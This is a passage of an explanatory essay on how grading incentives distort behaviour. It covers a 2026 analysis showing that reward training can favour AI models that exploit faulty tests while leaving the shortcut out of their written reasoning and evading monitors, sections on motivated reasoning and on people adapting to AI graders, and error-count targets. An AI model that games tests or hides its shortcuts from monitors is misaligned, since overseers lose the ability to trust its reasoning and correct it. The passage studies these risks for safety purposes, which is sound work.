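The penalty depended both on taking a shortcut and on writing about it, so the model could avoid it by giving up either one. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses this kind of incentive. Suppose a model succeeds at a task half the time by honest work and 90% of the time with a shortcut. Success earns 1 point, and a monitor deducts 1 point whenever it detects a shortcut. With invented detection rates, the average rewards are:

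| Behaviour | Average reward for the task | Chance of detection | Average reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.5 | None | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, openly discussed | 0.9 | 90% | 0.0 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |

Training would favour the unmentioned shortcut. A penalty of 5 points would reduce its average reward to 0.4, less than honest work would earn. But if the model learned to hide its shortcuts well enough to halve the chance of detection, the average would rise to 0.65, again more than honest work would earn. Baum argues that a better monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem, because more training can also make the model better at evading the monitor.

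Written reasoning is therefore most informative when the reward doesn't depend on it, since the model then gains nothing by leaving a shortcut out. If the reasoning shows that a model is exploiting a faulty test, developers can still repair the test, and the shortcut stops working whether or not the model mentions it. Google appears to follow this approach. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from Google's safety report in which the company explains that it uses its monitors' findings to make training tasks harder to exploit but avoids using them as a training signal.

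Even this puts some indirect pressure on the model, because the shortcuts that developers miss keep earning rewards. Choosing between finished models also adds pressure. A developer who trains ten versions and releases the one that set off the fewest alarms may be choosing the most honest version or the one that mentions its shortcuts least. Thezvi thinks such pressures have so far been too weak to seriously damage monitoring.

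Training can also favour motivated reasoning when nobody grades the reasoning, Baum argues. If a model produces a bad argument that a rule doesn't apply, then breaks the rule and succeeds, the reward reinforces the argument along with the action.

The good results with labelled maths steps are consistent with this. In those experiments, the written solution was the product, so a missing or false step made it worse. By contrast, an agent that exploits a faulty test can leave the exploit out of its reasoning and still pass. Rewarding an agent's actions falls between these two cases. A developer can check that an airline agent looked up a reservation before cancelling it, and the agent can't earn that reward just by writing that it did. But it could make the lookup and ignore the result, so someone would still have to check occasionally whether the lookups affect its decisions.

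Baum's argument is about what rewards can favour, but developers have other ways to influence a model. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Cheating therefore doesn't have to get worse with each new model, despite the incentive to hide shortcuts.

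### People who know that an AI will grade them

People also adapt to whoever grades them. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures. They told about half the workers that a graduate student would grade the captions, and the rest that ChatGPT would. The criteria were the same for everyone, and each caption in the top 30% for its picture earned a $1 bonus.

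| | Human grader expected | ChatGPT grader expected |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from people (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Workers who expected an AI grader wrote more in less time and pasted text about twice as often, which suggests that more of them used outside help, such as ChatGPT. Almog and colleagues know about the pasting because their web page recorded it; the captions alone would not have revealed it.

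It is less clear that the work got worse. Among captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the human graders preferred those by workers who expected a human grader. But longer captions often contain more detail, and the human graders gave about one more point for every additional 100 characters. Without an adjustment for length, the human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, and an employer who values detail might reasonably do the same.

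The experiment also doesn't isolate Goodhart's law, because both groups earned bonuses for high grades. It shows that the choice of grader can change how people work even when the criteria and bonuses stay the same. Employers have a strong incentive to use AI graders. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT took a day of programming and cost $11.67, while three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

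### Error counts as targets

Campbell's law is a warning to managers who might want to set a target for the number of errors people make and correct. It holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts corruption and distorts what it monitors. Manheim and Garrabrant, who quote the law, consider it closest to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

Campbell's law is a general observation and doesn't predict how many reports a particular target would suppress. But staff at the two Sydney hospitals reported only seven of the prescribing errors likely to cause harm, so they could have met a target of 50% fewer such reports by withholding four.

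A target for more corrections would have the opposite fault. A translator could meet it by replacing "take" with "swallow" in a leaflet that was already correct, and an AI reviewer by objecting to harmless wording. Either way, the manager could no longer tell a good draft from a bad one.

Counts that don't rely on voluntary reports are harder to manipulate, but it can still be done. The retract-and-reorder measure counts a wrong-patient order only if the clinician cancels it within ten minutes. If a hospital penalised clinicians for these events, someone who noticed a mistake after eight minutes could wait another three before cancelling. The software would not count the error, and the wrong patient would be more likely to get the drug.
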